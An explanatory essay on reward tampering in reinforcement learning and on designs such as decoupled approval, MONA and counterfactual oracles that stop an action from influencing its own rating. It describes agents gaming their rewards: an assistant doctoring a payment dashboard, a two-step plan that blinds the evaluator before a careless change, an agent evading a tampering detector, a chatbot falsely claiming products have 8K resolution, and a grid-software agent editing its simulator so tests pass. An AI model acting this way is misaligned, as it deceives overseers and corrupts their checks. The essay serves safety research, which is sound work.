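# Rating Actions Without Seeing Their Results: What Tamper-Resistant Feedback Gives Up

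## Judging an action before, after or without carrying it out

Reinforcement learning is a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program, which researchers call an agent, acts in an environment: a board game, a warehouse, a company's computer system. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cycle. At every time step the agent observes its state (the situation it is in), performs an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Over many rounds it learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each state, and training adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Since an action may pay off late, the usual aim is to maximise the expected total of all rewards from now on,

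$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In a board game, the rules determine the reward. Most useful work has no such rules, so an evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, rates what the agent does, and the rating serves as the reward. Often the evaluator rates an action's overall merit, including its likely long-term effects. Researchers call this kind of rating approval. An agent that learns from approval only needs to look for the next action with the highest rating, because the evaluator has already considered the long-term effects.

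The agent can often tamper with the system that rates it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Training raises the observed reward, so it favours an action that pushes that number up by breaking its link to the intended reward as readily as it favours doing the task. One of the paper's hypothetical cases is a self-driving car that stops driving because a bug in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at its destination without going there. The agent only has to stumble on such an exploit and collect the reward, which takes no malice and perhaps no understanding.

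*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested reward tampering in a simulated 3D world where the task was to gather apples. The reward signal was stored inside the world as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. An agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm ended up falsifying the signal in 78% of episodes, though nobody had told it to move the blocks, and its true score averaged 1.0. A comparison agent, whose rewards arrived by a channel it could not touch, scored 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in only 6% of episodes. The 78% is a rough figure, since results varied by about 20% across three training runs, and the researchers had built a world in which tampering was easy.

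One remedy is for the evaluator to rate what the agent proposes to do, and for that rating to stay the same whether or not anybody then does it. The action cannot corrupt its own rating, because the rating does not depend on the action having happened. The drawback is that the evaluator judges a prediction, and the action's real result never affects the rating.

### One change, two ratings

Suppose a company has an AI assistant maintain its payment software. The assistant proposes a new rule for retrying failed card payments. A manager must rate the proposal, either right after reading it or after the company has used the rule for a month.

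During the month, the manager learns things that reading would probably not have revealed. Customers tell the support desk that the shop charged them twice, a side effect of a conflict between the new rule and an old refund routine. An accountant finds a hidden defect, a rounding error that affects only payments in yen. There may also be good news, such as a tweak the manager thought pointless recovering a fair share of lost sales because one large bank rejects first attempts at busy hours.

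Some actions turn out much better than an evaluator would expect. In its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that baffled top players and looked like a blunder. Anyone who rated it on sight would have marked it down, but after the game those players understood that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the move as its example of an advantage that no human evaluator could have predicted.

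Now suppose the assistant's proposal has one more line. It changes how the software logs payments that time out, so the manager's dashboard stops counting them as failures. After a month, the dashboard shows half as many failures. Customers have as much trouble paying as before, but the manager gives the change top marks. Training the assistant on that rating teaches it to write more lines like this one.

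If the manager had rated the proposal on reading it, the doctored dashboard could not have raised the rating, because it did not exist yet. The manager might well have overlooked the line, but then the line would not have raised the rating either, and training would have given the assistant no reason to include it. Waiting through a month of use reveals the double charges, but it also gives the change time to distort what the manager's instruments show.

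### Tampering, gaming and the number of steps

The doctored dashboard is a case of tampering, which means changing the process that produces the ratings instead of doing the task well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists several parts of this process that an agent might interfere with, including the feedback that trains the reward model (the program that learns to score behaviour), the observations the reward is based on, the code that computes the reward, and the machine register that holds the final number. In the payment company, these would be the manager's judgement, the dashboard, the program that converts ratings into a training signal, and the memory location that stores that signal.

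Tampering is one kind of reward hacking, which is any behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would reject if they understood it. In another kind, the assistant could cut the failure rate by having the software decline every foreign card before payment begins. The dashboard would still be accurate, but the failure rate would be a poor measure of what the company wanted. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this gaming from tampering because the agent exploits an existing flaw in the reward and leaves the measuring process alone. Rating the proposal before installation does not prevent such gaming, because a manager who cares only about the failure rate and correctly predicts that it will fall will give the proposal top marks.

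Farquhar and colleagues also divide reward hacking by the number of actions it takes. A single-step hack takes one action, such as a chatbot reply that gets a high rating by flattering the user's existing beliefs. A multi-step hack requires at least two actions in combination. In one of their test environments, a small grid, the agent earns a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when it sees a block go in. The hack is to push a block into the camera's line of sight and then score twice. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch, partly because early steps can impair the evaluator's view of later ones.

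Either kind of hack could happen at the payment company. If the manager rates after a month, the logging line is a single-step hack, because the change inflates its own rating. A multi-step hack would take two proposals. In March the assistant alters the dashboard, and in April it proposes a careless change, which the manager approves because the dashboard shows the software working very well.

Rating every proposal before installation is not enough to stop the March-and-April version. The March change gains nothing in March, but ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total of all rewards, so April's high rating reinforces the March action that made it possible. Decoupled approval and MONA are two training designs that address this problem by combining approval ratings with a rule that gives an action no credit for later ratings.

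### What the evaluator knows

An evaluator gives a foresight rating without seeing an action's result, based on what they expect the action to lead to, and a hindsight rating after seeing the result. Neither rating requires anyone to carry out the action in the real world. The result behind a hindsight rating may come from a simulation, and a foresight rating may concern a change that the company never installs. Uesato and colleagues concede that rating an action nobody takes can make the evaluator's job harder, since it means imagining consequences that nobody will observe. Some question-answering designs similarly train only on answers that no person has read.

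Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the contrast a formal shape. They consider a person who consults an AI system and then acts on the advice. Let $z$ stand for the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ for the state of the world, and $EU(s,z)$ for the benefit the person can expect from then on. In slightly simplified notation, the two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[EU(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}(\cdot \mid z^{W})}\left[EU(s,z)\right].$$

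The formulas differ only in where their picture of the world comes from. The foresight value uses the person's belief $b$, which depends on $z$ and therefore on what the AI system has just told them. The hindsight value uses a world model $P^W$, a program that simulates outcomes, and the designers can keep the conversation out of that program's input $z^W$. A chatbot that learns from ratings at the end of a conversation has an incentive to make $b$ more optimistic. In Liang and colleagues' shopping trials, one such chatbot told a customer who required 8K resolution that two of the products on offer had it, when neither did.

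A proposed change can't corrupt its own foresight rating by falsifying a dashboard, but a persuasive proposal can easily mislead the rater.

### What the evaluator rates

Process supervision and outcome supervision are a different pair of terms, though they can be confused with this one. Process supervision rewards an agent's steps according to how good someone judges them to be, while outcome supervision rewards the agent according to the final result. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes them by the labels the learner receives. Outcome supervision provides the whole sequence of steps and its outcome, and process supervision adds a label for whether each step was valid.

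Process and outcome concern what the evaluator rates, while foresight and hindsight concern what the evaluator knows at the time. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, and Ought, a research organisation that favours process supervision, came close to doing so in a 2022 essay. In its example of an AI adviser on business decisions, the outcome-based version optimises for actions that look good in hindsight, and the process-based version imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. This fairly describes two common designs, but the other two combinations also exist.

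| | Foresight | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Process** | The manager reads one proposed edit and rates it | The manager rates that edit after a month of payments |
| **Outcome** | The manager reads the finished release and rates it, uninstalled | The manager rates the release after a month of payments |

Rating a step in light of its result is routine. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) note that a person who evaluates reasoning steps may be judging the steps themselves or "deferring to evaluations of their resulting outcomes". They trained one model on human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct, and another on labels that marked every step by whether the complete solution had reached the right answer.

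Many later systems drop the human verdicts. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), CodePRM derives labels for programming steps from search and from running the code, and AlphaMath derives step labels directly from outcomes. The term "process reward model" hides the difference. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for a judge of whether a step is correct, and others for an estimate of the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer.

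*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a borderline case, a model that judges each step of a solution as well as the whole. Training rewards only the verdict on the whole, and the step verdicts are used afterwards. The model can then rate a new step without being told where it led, so the rating is made in foresight even though the model learned from results known in hindsight.

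The opposite corner of the table, a final answer that nobody uses, is just as common. In the school word problems that Uesato and colleagues studied, a program compares the final number with a reference answer. This is outcome supervision, but nobody builds or buys anything based on the number, and there is no dashboard to alter.

Feedback that is "process-based" does not necessarily resist tampering. If a step's label depends on what happened after the step, the step can influence its own label. Farquhar and colleagues therefore insist that approval must not depend on observing an action's consequences, and they note that this rules out several automatic methods of producing step labels, including AlphaMath's. Decoupled approval meets this stricter condition, which is why Uesato and colleagues call it "a particularly pure version of process-based feedback".

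### When the loss might be worth bearing

If no rating may depend on execution, an evaluator can reject good actions whose value shows only in their results. In Go, this would be a bad tradeoff. The rules define winning exactly, so results are safe to learn from, and an evaluator who rated moves on sight would have rejected AlphaGo's Move 37. The tradeoff looks much better where the evaluator sees results only through instruments that the agent can alter, and where a mistake would be serious.

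Payment software is an intermediate case. Whether the money arrives is a matter of fact, but the manager mostly relies on the dashboard. Whether to rate a proposal on reading it or a month later depends on how much a careful reader could have worked out about the double charges in advance, and on how often proposals that read well turn out to be bad. It also depends on whether some of the month's evidence, such as the bank's own statements, could reach the manager through a channel the assistant cannot tamper with.

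## Reward designs that keep an action from affecting its own rating

### Rating the proposal first

The simplest way to keep a doctored dashboard from affecting a rating is to collect the rating before the agent acts. Uesato and colleagues describe such a scheme, called Human-in-the-loop Approval. The agent sends a supervisor a text description of its proposed action, and the supervisor scores the proposal before the agent acts. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The designers may also let a very low score block the action, but the protection doesn't depend on blocking, because a tampering action that goes ahead happens too late to change its own score.

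The score leaves out everything that happens afterwards, so the double charges, the yen rounding error and the sales recovered from the large bank don't count for or against this retry rule. The payments manager does find out about them, though, and can apply that knowledge to the next proposal.

Uesato and colleagues call the scheme impractical because a person has to answer before every step the agent takes. It also allows the March-and-April hack unless the designers add myopic optimization, setting the discount $\gamma$ to 0 so that only the action's own rating counts. The altered dashboard may still fool the manager in April, but training no longer rewards the assistant for altering it.

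Myopic optimization also discards information. If an honest mistake in March causes failures in April, April's low ratings don't discourage the March action. The action is discouraged only if the manager foresaw the trouble when rating it in March.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval gets similar protection from a random draw, so nobody has to wait for the evaluator. At each step, the agent randomly draws two actions from its policy. It carries out one, asks the evaluator about the other, and learns only from the answer.

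The underlying model comes from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, who call it a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$ and submits a query $k$, which here is also an action. The evaluator's true rating of the query is $\delta(s,k)$. Meanwhile the world moves to a new state $s'$, which depends on $a$. What reaches the agent is

$$\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k)),$$

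where $c$, the corruption function, stands for everything that can go wrong between the evaluator's true rating and the number the agent learns from. An executed action can tamper with the rating only by way of $s'$.

If $c$ could be anything at all, no agent could learn. It might overwrite every rating with the same constant, for instance. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that tampering adds a fixed amount to the rating, and that this amount depends on the new state but not on the query:

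$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

A button that bumps up the agent's score counter would fit this description. Their policy-gradient algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. Observe the state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ and, independently, a query $k$ from the same policy $\pi_\theta$.
3. Carry out $a$, which moves the world to $s'$.
4. Receive the rating of the query, $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
5. Update the policy's parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

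The gradient in the last step is the direction to move $\theta$ to make $k$ more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Setting $k = a$ in the second step reduces the procedure to ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

The proof that the tampering cancels takes two lines. The expected update, leaving out $\alpha$, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

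The last term splits into a product only because $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the agent drew the two independently. The second factor of that product is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so a bonus that goes equally to every query can't make all of them more likely. On average, the update is the same as it would have been with uncorrupted ratings. In ordinary training, $a$ and $k$ are the same action, so the product doesn't split and the bonus still goes to the action that caused it.

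### The cancellation in numbers

Suppose the payment assistant can make a useful fix, which the manager would rate 1, or a tampering edit, which the manager would rate 0. Carrying out the tampering edit adds 10 to whatever rating the assistant receives in that step. The assistant currently picks each action half the time.

| | Rating received for the useful fix | Rating received for the tampering edit |
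|---|---|---|
| **The assistant carries out the useful fix** | 1 | 0 |
| **The assistant carries out the tampering edit** | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training collects ratings only for the action that the assistant carried out, so the fix gets a 1 and tampering gets a 10. Tampering therefore looks better by 9. Decoupled training samples all four cells equally often. The fix is rated 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and tampering is rated 0 or 10, for an average of 5. The fix looks better by 1, which is the true difference.

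The update formula agrees. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing the fix. At even odds, the gradient term is $+\tfrac12$ for the fix and $-\tfrac12$ for tampering. The expected push on $\theta$ is

$$\text{ordinary: } \tfrac12(1)(\tfrac12) + \tfrac12(10)(-\tfrac12) = -2.25,$$

$$\text{decoupled: } \tfrac14(1 + 11)(\tfrac12) + \tfrac14(0 + 10)(-\tfrac12) = +0.25.$$

Ratings free of tampering would also give $+0.25$, but the guarantee covers only this average. The four possible decoupled pushes are 0.5, 5.5, 0 and −5, so the assistant needs many pushes to distinguish the true signal of 0.25 from the noise.

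Uesato and colleagues ran these same numbers in a two-state test world and found a problem with Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate. When the estimates favour tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so the ratings it gets for tampering tend to be inflated. When they favour the fix, it mostly asks about the fix and gets ratings without the bonus. The action it takes and the action it asks about are drawn independently at each step, but they are correlated over training because the same estimates drive both.

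Their correction scales each update in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. With this correction, the estimates favoured the useful action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 runs without it and none with ordinary approval training. The policy-gradient version doesn't need the correction, and the same result occurred in 95 runs. In the other runs, the starting preference for tampering was so strong that the agent hardly ever tried the alternative.

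### What the proof takes for granted

Real tampering often favours some ratings over others. For example, an edit that leads the manager to believe dashboard edits are good for the company will raise only the ratings of dashboard edits. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the ratings of queries about itself. They accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

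Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. Questions about the fix then always return a rating of 1. Questions about tampering return 10 if the assistant tampers in the same step and 0 otherwise, so their average is $10q$ if it tampers with probability $q$. When $q$ is below 0.1, the fix has the higher average and training eliminates tampering, but when $q$ is above 0.1, training makes tampering increasingly common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that something like this holds in general, so that decoupling would still work as long as self-aggrandizing actions stay rare, but they don't prove it.

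They also assume that the user knows the environment well enough to rate actions accurately. The ratings must be good enough that picking the best-rated action at every step also earns the most true reward in the long run. The mathematics protects the ratings on their way to the agent but doesn't establish that they are right. The payments manager, for example, would have to know about the old refund routine and the yen rounding before anything goes wrong.

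Asking for opinions can even make feedback less reliable. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who reads inaccurate news. The supervisor's ratings will be badly wrong, because they approve of actions they would reject if they knew better. Their bank balance doesn't depend on what they believe, so a reward based on it would be more reliable in this case.

### Decoupled approval in the apple world

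The apple-gathering world with the movable blocks runs on REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. In the main task, each small apple is worth 1 point. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor, and taking the large apple ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read off the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the number the evaluator had written there.

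| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards through an untouchable channel | 6% | 14.8 |

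The agent in the bottom row gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a fair measure of how often an agent knocks them by accident. With decoupled approval and policy gradients, the rate fell to the same level.

The detector caught every episode in which a separate, ordinary agent tampered. It did badly against an agent that trained against it, which learned to spin between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to recognise tampering, and the simulated evaluator in these runs didn't try to rate it lower.

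Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from myopic optimization. The plain approval agents in the table, which are myopic but not decoupled, tampered far less than the ordinary agent. They gathered apples until their route happened to bring them next to a block, and then they threw it or carried it around. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. In another task, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, a plain approval agent tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling had almost nothing left to remove. The evaluator in that task had learned to disapprove of tampering, which may explain the difference.

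These results are encouraging about tampering, but they give little evidence of how much is lost when the evaluator can't see an action's results. The evaluator was a neural network trained in the same world with secure access to the true rewards, so its ratings were almost guaranteed to meet the accuracy assumption. The available tampering was also mild. Kumar and colleagues point out that moving the blocks can shift every rating by a constant or alter the current one, but can't permanently raise the ratings of only selected actions. Uesato and colleagues say that even this world doesn't satisfy their assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some violation of it. In a further test on 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds, the decoupled policy-gradient agent achieved at least 80% of the evaluator's own return in all of them, while the standard policy-gradient agent did so in 35%.

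### MONA

Decoupled approval trains on an action that the agent may never carry out. MONA trains on the action it does carry out and restricts what may go into the rating. Farquhar and colleagues write its objective as

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\,r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the instantaneous reward, which the step earns immediately, and $r^A$ is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula includes nothing from later steps. If the payment assistant edits one file, $r^I$ might depend on whether the file compiles, and $r^A$ is the manager's forecast of how much the edit will help the business.

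Designers can make the approval as thorough as they like, as long as it doesn't draw on the action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest hand-written scoring functions, models of human preferences, AI raters given a list of principles, prediction markets, and even a research project on whether a step is wise. They also allow the agent to argue for its action before it is rated, but warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

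In MONA, therefore, an action's later consequences can't affect its approval, and the optimizer doesn't credit the action with later rewards. MONA still uses the immediate reward, so some results do affect training.

Farquhar and colleagues prove which things the agent has a reason to influence. Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects and in which some points stand for decisions and others for rewards. By a result from earlier work, a decision carries an incentive to control some variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts for that decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run all the way to the end of the episode:

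$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The agent thus has an incentive to control every state and reward from now on. Under MONA, only $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$ count for the action $a_i$, so each causal chain runs from the action to the current state and then to one of those two rewards. The agent has an incentive to control the current state and those two rewards, but not $s_{i+1}$ or anything later, so it can't gain from the March edit's effects in April.

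The agent can still influence the current approval, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. The plain approval agents in the apple world were also myopic, and their ratings were forecasts of long-term value, but they still tampered in 18% to 26% of episodes because they could move a block before the rating reached them. A MONA designer concerned about tampering can record the approval before the action takes effect, or use the separate query from decoupled approval.

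The theorem is about incentives, and an agent can do things that its training gives it no incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues note that a step with high approval might set up a later hack by accident, and that a model might pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that the optimizer searches for. This seems right, since a plan that fools people over many steps is unlikely to arise by chance. In their experiments, MONA agents avoided the multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning found. They also show that a slightly longer horizon can lower the total reward. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the best possible total, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

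How well a MONA agent performs depends heavily on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues show that if $r^A$ equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. If $r^A$ equals the expected future reward under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it takes the best action available, assuming the expert will handle the rest. Both results define reward by the task's own reward function and require $r^A$ to forecast it exactly, so they don't cover an evaluator who overlooks the refund routine.

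### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Its answers are its actions, and people act on them. Suppose an oracle's designers reward it for accurate forecasts of a company's profits, and the company's investors believe those forecasts. The oracle can earn the reward by predicting well, or by naming a figure that comes true because the investors read it.

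Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed to score only the answers that nobody reads. After the oracle has answered, a random device triggers an "erasure" with some small probability. In that case no person sees the answer. An automated system stores it, waits for the truth to emerge and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is

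$$R = I_E \, S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the answer, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that pays best on average for an answer equal to the expected value of $F$. Take $S = -(F-o)^2$. Given an erasure, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(F-o)^2 \mid E\big] = -\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2.$$

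The answer can't affect $F$, because nobody has read it. The oracle does best by making the last bracket zero with the answer $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ when nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast. If the forecast was public, the profit was 70% of the fixed figure plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 20, a counterfactual oracle learns to forecast 20, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to $14 + 12 = 26$. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on public forecasts would do better to forecast 35, because the company would then make $14 + 21 = 35$, exactly as forecast. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw and stayed above zero on public ones.

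So the oracle's score, unlike the manager's, depends on how accurate its answer is. The score leaves out the effect of using the answer, which matters more for some questions than others. If the payment company asks how many payments will fail next month, it learns how many would fail if nobody had a warning, which is what a warning should contain. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Questions about what to do are harder to handle. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, in the erased episodes, somebody tests the treatment without having read the oracle's answer. Otherwise there is no result to score. The method is also slow, because the oracle learns only from erased answers, which might be one in a hundred.

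*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the other. No chain of arrows leads from the answer through the real world to the reward, so by the criterion behind MONA's theorem, the oracle has no incentive to steer the real world.

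The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the scheme in terms of ordinary machine learning. The designers pick cases at random, obtain the correct answer to each without any influence from the system, and keep training on them for as long as the system is in use. An erasure means that the current case has been picked for training. Paul Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* applies the same kind of random selection to actions. Each time the system is about to act, it consults a person with very small probability. Otherwise, it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

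The scheme has weak points. If users respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this, and its forecast will describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. One reader of the post worried that this could happen by accident if several firms each ran their own stock-market oracle. Each oracle would learn from episodes in which the others' forecasts were public, and manipulative forecasts might return. Another reader pointed out that a physical machine computes the score, and that a clever enough system might interfere with it. Armstrong and O'Rourke had explicitly required that machine to be secure.

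### Three degrees of blindness

All four designs keep the effects of an executed action from influencing that action's training signal. They don't require that the evaluator never find out what happens, which would give up far more.

Suppose the manager rates the retry rule on Monday and the company installs it on Tuesday. A month later, the manager knows about the double charges. That rating doesn't change, but the manager can use this knowledge when rating later rules. When the assistant next proposes a retry rule, the manager will ask about the refund routine. Rating before execution allows this kind of learning, and so does the counterfactual oracle, whose users can watch what happens after they act on a published answer even though the score ignores it.

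Suppose the company never installs the rule, because the assistant drew it as a query and carried out something else. Nobody will learn whether it would have charged customers twice, so the manager has to judge it from the results of other changes. This is usually the case under decoupled approval, though how often depends on the policy. An assistant that chooses evenly between two actions draws the same one for the query and for execution half the time, and one that chooses evenly among ten does so a tenth of the time. As training concentrates the policy on one action, the manager sees that action's results quite often and the results of the alternatives hardly ever.

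An evaluator who never saw results would be like a contractor who reads proposals and never hears from the company again, and whose ratings are no better informed after a year than on the first day. None of the four designs requires this. The apple-world experiments resemble it because the evaluator was a network that stayed fixed while the agent trained, but that network had learned from true rewards beforehand.

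MONA's theorem doesn't require the evaluator to ignore earlier episodes. April's rating may draw on what the manager learned from March's edit, provided that March's edit gets no credit for April's rating. Farquhar and colleagues' advice to avoid "the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world" is stricter if taken literally, and might rule out this use of earlier episodes.

The strict requirements of these designs therefore sacrifice less than they first appear to. The evaluator misses a surprise, such as the first double charge or a Move 37, when rating the action that produces it, but can still apply the lesson to similar actions later. However, an evaluator who learns from the results of other actions will also learn from doctored results. If the manager looks at the altered dashboard in April and concludes that logging changes cut failures, the manager will rate logging changes higher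 and other actions the same as before. This is self-aggrandizing tampering, which the decoupled approval proof doesn't cover. Myopic training would still give the March edit no credit for the manager's mistake, but every later logging change would earn a high rating in a single step.

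## The case for rating actions by foresight alone

Supporters of foresight ratings accept that a manager who has watched a retry rule run for a month knows more about it than one who has only read it. But they argue that this extra knowledge becomes less reliable as agents get better at shaping what evaluators see. They also argue that it is worth losing some good ideas to have an agent with nothing to gain from fooling its evaluator later.

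### Approval-directed agents

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2014, using an AI agent called Arthur and a person called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every option if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the option with the highest estimate. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement, compares this with a goal-directed design, in which programmers write a utility function that scores outcomes and the agent tries to maximise it:

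$$a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(a)\right], \qquad a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(\text{outcome of } a)\right].$$

Here $V(a)$ is the extent to which Hugh would, on reflection, consider $a$ a good action, and $U$ is the utility function.

Christiano acknowledged a drawback of having Arthur play the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, since a goal-directed program should play the ones that actually are. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker player of the two limits how well Arthur plays.

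The main attraction of this design is that its failures are mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody soon notices. A small mistake in a utility function is more dangerous, because a capable agent will pursue the mistaken goal against its users' wishes and has a reason to conceal the problem. Hugh's job is also easier than the programmers', because he compares only the actions available now, while they must write a utility function that ranks every future the agent might bring about. Christiano therefore hoped to start with a modest agent and an ordinary evaluator and improve them together.

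When Arthur is unsure, approval guards against disasters only if Hugh's ratings reflect how bad a disaster would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur can drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. Suppose the alternative is a long detour, and Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for the bridge and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, the bridge's expected rating is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

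Christiano was less strict about foresight than later designers. In one version of his proposal, the agent, Arthur, learns from examples, and his human overseer, Hugh, may rate any action at any time, perhaps after seeing how it turned out. Christiano expected Arthur not to try to manipulate these late ratings, but he wouldn't have used this version where the stakes were high. Farquhar and colleagues, who cite approval-directed agents as a forerunner of MONA, don't let observed consequences affect the approval.

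### Outcomes that agents can game, and outcomes that come too late

Ought's 2022 essay makes a broader case against training on outcomes. Designers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward agents based on measurements that rise when things seem good. As agents improve, they put more of their effort into raising the measurements. If the easiest way to do that is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, they will eventually do it.

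The essay also argues that many important tasks have no usable outcomes. If it takes thirty years to find out whether a forecast about a vaccine was right, the answer can't be used to train this year's model. But outcomes are plentiful for tasks like keeping people watching videos or persuading somebody in a short conversation. Ought therefore worries that training on outcomes will make AI good at persuasion long before it is good at policy.

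People already trust a lot of work without seeing results from similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the magnetic record in the surrounding sediment, and they rely on this reasoning because they can't go back and check. Ought wants AI systems to earn trust in the same way, which requires breaking each long task into short pieces that make sense on their own.

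This is an argument for process supervision, and it only partly supports foresight ratings. The point about timing is strong for a thirty-year forecast, where no hindsight is available, but weak for the payments manager, who can have the results in a month. For that manager, the argument about gaming is the only reason to rate early.

Ought concedes that outcome-based training has prevailed in the past. Systems trained end to end on a final score replaced early vision and language systems, which had carefully designed parts. A reader of Ought's essay objected that anyone running a process-based system would face strong pressure to switch to end-to-end training too. Another replied that the people maintaining such a system have their own reason not to switch, because a system trained only on a final score may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions.

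Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the worry about gaming as a theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and deontological if it scores actions directly. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

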